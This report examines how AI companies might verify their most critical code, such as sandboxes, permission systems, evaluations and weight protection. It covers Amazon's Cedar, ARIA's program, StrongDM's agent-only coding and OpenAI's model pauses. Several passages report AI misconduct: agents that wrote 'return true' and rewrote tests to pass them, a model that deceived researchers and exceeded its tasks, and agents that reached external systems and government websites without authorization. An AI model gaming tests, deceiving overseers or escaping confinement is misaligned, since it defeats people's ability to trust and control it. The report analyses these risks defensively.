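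For single experiments, checking afterward often makes more sense than checking first. In the earlier example of 200 ideas, 28 appeared to work. A company that checked only those 28 would spend an average of 2.8 hours on checking per idea instead of 20. In the simple model, this raises the overall speedup from 3.3 to 7.8 without any faster checking. The company would miss the one good idea that a bug had made look like a failure, but that is a small loss. This approach works only if a faulty experiment does no harm beyond giving a wrong answer. It would be a bad way to check code that gives an AI agent access to the company's other systems, because the damage could happen before anyone checked the code.

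## Which code needs the strongest checks, and would developers wait for them?

At an AI company, the best candidates for formal proof are the programs that protect model weights and confine AI agents. A fault in these programs could do lasting harm, and people can state fairly precisely what the programs must do. Safety evaluations and reward calculations may matter as much, but they are harder to specify, so they still need people who understand the code. Developers have delayed some work over safety, but mainly because of how their models behaved rather than to wait for code checks.

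| Code | What an unnoticed fault could do | What people can specify | Most useful checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to model weights | Let someone steal or change a model | Who may read or copy the files | Proof, and testers who try to break in |
| Isolation of running agents | Let an agent reach other systems | Which files and networks an agent can use | Proof, and testers who try to break out |
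| Permission systems | Let an agent do something nobody approved | How the system applies its rules, but not whether the rules are wise | Proof for the system, human review for the rules |
| Safety evaluations | Make a dangerous model look safe | How to score answers, but not whether the test measures danger | Close human review, with tests of the scoring |
| Reward calculation | Train a model to behave badly | The formula, but not whether it rewards the right thing | Human review, and study of the trained model |
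| Throwaway experiments | Waste some time and computing power | Usually very little | Light testing, and a second look at good results |

The order is a judgment call, and a faulty safety evaluation could easily do more harm than a faulty permission check. But the table shows that code whose faults could do more harm isn't always easier to specify.

Recent events support putting isolation and permissions near the top of the list. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Proof would help with only part of this problem, because an agent can still get out of a correct sandbox if someone configures it to allow too much network access.

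Proving only the most critical code correct also takes much less work. If that code makes up 1% of a million-line codebase, or 10,000 lines, verifying it at the rate of the xv6 project would take about 300 person-days, compared with 140 person-years for the whole codebase. The critical part stays this small only if the company designs its systems to keep it separate from the rest.

Evaluations need a different kind of attention because a program can correctly follow a rule that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a program asks a model 500 dangerous questions and counts every reply without harmful content as a refusal. If 200 replies come back empty because of a crash, and the model refuses 150 of the other 300 questions, the program reports a refusal rate of 70% when the true rate is 50%. A proof could still show that the program follows its counting rule, but someone who knew the evaluation's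 purpose would have a good chance of seeing that the rule was wrong.

Neither proof nor code review can show whether a reward will produce good behavior, so researchers have to train a model and study it. Proof and review are usually not worth the effort for throwaway experiments. But people reuse code they meant to throw away, and a quick scoring script may end up in a safety evaluation. A company could require a full check whenever code moves into a more important role. It also needs to run experiments inside a reliable sandbox, because even a throwaway script can do serious damage if it has access to the model's weights.

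### Amazon's middle course

Amazon used both proof and testing to check Cedar, an open-source system that determines whether a user or program may do something, such as edit a document. A company writes its rules as "permit" and "forbid" policies. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

A small mistake in a policy can give the wrong person access. Suppose a policy forbids outsiders from opening documents marked secret, but its author misspells the name of the field that holds the mark. The policy then causes an error, so Cedar ignores it. If another policy permits access, the outsider can open the document. Cedar has a validator that looks for such mistakes before a policy is used, so a bug in the validator could create a security hole.

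*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes Amazon's two-part method. The team first wrote a short, readable version of Cedar's main components in Lean and proved properties of it. One theorem is that a forbid policy overrides any permit policy. The hardest to prove is that a policy accepted by the validator will never cause a type error, such as looking up a field that doesn't exist, on requests in the expected format.

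The team then wrote the production version in Rust, adding features such as helpful error messages, and used differential testing to compare it with the Lean version on millions of random inputs. The Lean version serves as both the specification and the test oracle, which provides the expected output for each input.

The Lean version has 1,673 lines and its proofs have 5,714, while the production code has 15,693. At 200 lines an hour, a person could read the Lean version in a little over eight hours and the production code in about 78. Building the Lean version and its proofs took about six months, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*. The hardest proof took 18 person-days, and a computer can recheck all the proofs in about three minutes.

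Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator's design, including one that could make it run forever. Testing found 21 more, 10 by comparing the two versions and 11 by checking general properties of the production code, such as whether Cedar could write out a policy and read it back unchanged.

In one case, the two versions disagreed about the length of a piece of text because they counted different units. The letter "é", for example, can be one character but two bytes. The team decided the feature would confuse users and removed it. In another case, the error was in the Lean version, which rejected a valid internet address.

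Testing also missed at least nine bugs. Three needed inputs that the random generator was very unlikely to produce, three involved badly formed input that it didn't try, and three were in functions that the team hadn't tested. One of the nine was in the production code for `in`, which checks whether a user belongs to a group and is central to many access decisions. A proof could have ruled out this kind of error if it had covered the production code rather than the Lean version.

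The team chose not to verify the Rust code directly because the available tools did not support enough of the language. AI agents have since proved properties of compiled programs, so a company starting today might attempt a full proof for its most critical code. But the short version would still be useful, because people can read it and decide whether it describes what they want the code to do.

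Amazon now uses Lean to verify Cedar, the policy language that limits what AI agents can do on one of its services. Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, says in Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language* that the scariest failures are silent ones, in which a policy allows an agent to do something its designers never intended. He says formal verification eliminates this risk, but a proof that Cedar applies policies correctly doesn't show that a company wrote the right policies.

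Cedar can also help with that problem through a tool that translates two sets of policies into logic and searches for a request that one set allows and the other doesn't. If an AI agent rewrites a company's policies, a person could use the tool to look for newly allowed requests without reading every line, but someone would still have to decide whether the new access is acceptable.

### ARIA's plan for larger systems

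ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program aims to make machine-checked proof practical for much larger systems. In the May 2026 thesis quoted at the start of this report, Ammann, who directs the program, argues that because AI agents write software faster than anyone can verify it, society suffers security failures that better checks would have prevented and misses out on useful AI systems that people don't trust enough to adopt.

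The thesis supports its claim about speed with an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit. The researchers estimated that this would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The experiment is strong evidence that AI writes software quickly, but it does not measure how quickly people or AI can check that software.

ARIA's original program, announced in 2024, aimed to show that AI could work in critical fields under mathematical safety guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". AI has since improved faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from training specialized models to building proof tools. It also concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

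ARIA now funds work on tools and applications. Existing proof software is designed for people who edit text files, while the new tools should let many agents work on one large proof and recheck only what has changed. As AI takes over the proofs, trust depends more on the specifications, so other teams study how people can write and audit them. The program also funds research on whose preferences a specification should reflect, for example about how much risk is acceptable.

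The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security-critical software for real use, with proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each system. The attacks are a sensible test because they may reveal assumptions that the proofs don't account for.

The program would succeed in a narrow sense if it produced working tools and convincing demonstrations on important systems before it ends in late 2027. Ammann's larger goal is for others to keep using and improving the tools afterward, so that verification becomes cheaper and covers more kinds of systems. These are reasonable goals for a research program, but ARIA could meet them while the amount of unverified code kept growing.

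ARIA focuses on critical infrastructure rather than AI companies' own research code, but its list of possible applications includes operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and protection of the software supply chain, all of which AI companies need. The timing is less favorable, because the program ends in the same year that the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers.

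### Two companies, two decisions

Amazon releases a new version of Cedar only when its Lean version, proofs and tests are up to date. StrongDM, whose products also control access to computer systems, chose almost the opposite policy for its AI team. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the team's rules that people must not write or review code.

The team learned early that ordinary tests were not enough. Its agents sometimes wrote `return true`, which passes a narrow test without doing the job, and they could also rewrite tests stored alongside the code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios" describing what a user wants to do, and often kept them outside the codebase. It also had agents build imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive, so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without affecting the real ones.

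AI judges estimate what fraction of the runs would satisfy a user. This is a reasonable measure for many products but a poor one for security. If 9,990 of 10,000 runs succeed, the score is 99.9%, but one of the ten failures might let a stranger read private files. An attacker would look for that failure even if ordinary users might never encounter it.

In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes visiting the three-person team in October 2025, when it already had working demonstrations after three months. He was impressed by the imitation services but called security software the last thing you would expect people to build from unreviewed AI code. He also questioned the cost. McCarthy suggests that each engineer use at least $1,000 of AI tokens a day, about $20,000 a month.

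StrongDM's policy shows that at least one company will give up human review even for security software, and that doing so can require a lot of work on other checks. McCarthy gives no defect rate or comparison with reviewed code, so we can't tell whether the software is safe. A team of three is also weak evidence of what a large AI company would do.

Standard contracts give software companies little reason to be more careful. Stanford Law School points out that these contracts limit a seller's liability in the same way whether dozens of engineers reviewed the code or nobody did. A company could instead offer a warranty based on its test scores, but insurers have no established way to price that risk, and customers have no accepted standard for judging the scores.

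OpenAI was more cautious in September 2026, when it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October, but that it tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

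The decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay when its own tests go badly. But OpenAI had seen specific failures in a finished model, a warning that developers don't get from code nobody has read. A bug in the testing software could even have made the same model appear to pass. OpenAI also made the decision while the industry was under unusual pressure, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Customers did not wait long, since OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

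OpenAI's pauses in training are better evidence about internal code. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI uses "critical" for a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. In September the company again paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. By then it had disclosed that some AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization.

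These pauses show that a developer will stop valuable work to improve isolation and security, which belong at the top of the ranking. However, the pauses followed specific incidents or alarming test results, so we can't infer from them whether OpenAI would wait for a proof of its sandbox when nothing had gone wrong.

### What official rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that a model that reaches the critical level needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during its development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. That would be difficult without a reliable sandbox and good protection for the model's weights, but the requirement sets a level of risk rather than a standard for checking code. OpenAI's separate framework for California and European Union rules relies on legal thresholds for the computing power used to train a model. These thresholds identify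 large models but not critical pieces of code.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) describes the safeguards OpenAI had added by September. The company monitors everything Astra does, including its written reasoning, and the model must pass an alignment test before wider use inside the company. OpenAI also strengthened the isolation of its research systems. All of these safeguards depend on internal code. A bug in the monitoring program, for example, could hide the behavior it was supposed to report. The safeguards therefore imply a need to check that code, but the requirements described here don't include a method for doing so.

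Members of Congress have proposed stronger outside supervision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

These provisions mainly cover models, not the code that trains and confines them. Evaluators inside a company might still examine its sandbox or testing software, if the law gave them access and they had the necessary skills. Liability for an agent's escape could also give a developer more reason to verify its sandbox. But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after passage, or mid-2028 even if Congress passed it immediately.

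Formal proofs could make an evaluator's job easier, because an outsider can rerun a proof checker without trusting the company or reading the whole program. Ammann notes that the outsider also needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system in use, and that companies may want to keep sensitive details private. ARIA's program is looking for ways to meet both needs.

### Human understanding as a brake

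One response to fast automated research is to require that people understand important code before a company uses it. Experts can compare the code with what the researchers intended, including requirements that nobody wrote down. They may also notice deliberate sabotage that an AI reviewer would miss or conceal. The requirement would also keep research from moving much faster than people can follow. Supporters see this delay as a benefit, at least until automatic checks are reliable enough to replace human understanding.

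How much the rule would reduce output depends on how much code it covers. In the earlier example, an engineer merges 800 lines a day. If every engineer also spent three hours a day reading code at 200 lines an hour, the company could check 600 lines per engineer each day. A rule covering all code would therefore cut output by a quarter. If better AI later doubled the possible output to 1,600 lines, the same rule would hold back more than 60% of it.

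If the rule covered only the most important tenth of the code, each engineer would have 80 lines a day to read, which would take 24 minutes. A company could easily spare that time, but the rule would do little to slow research. A rule broad enough to slow research would take up a lot of engineers' time, so companies would have a strong reason to weaken it.

Competition makes that reason stronger. If reading all the code slowed a company's research by a quarter, a rival that skipped it could do in nine months what the careful company did in a year. The slowdown would be smaller if computing power limits research more than coding does. But no company could easily tell whether its rivals were following the rule, and a company could appear to comply while its reviewers skimmed the code.

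Some developers say they would accept a common limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. Lehane says individual companies' work won't be enough and calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. These statements are easy to make, but OpenAI's pauses did delay work. Even so, a company that pauses after an alarming incident may not agree to a permanent limit on how much code it can use.

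A shared rule would be more credible if outsiders could check that developers were following it. An evaluator could choose 60 recent changes to critical code at random and ask the responsible engineers to explain them without AI help. If all 60 explanations were satisfactory, the 3/N rule used earlier for testing would let the evaluator be 95% confident that people understood at least about 95% of such changes. This would take far less time than reading all the code, though the evaluator would need enough expertise to recognize a confident but mistaken explanation.
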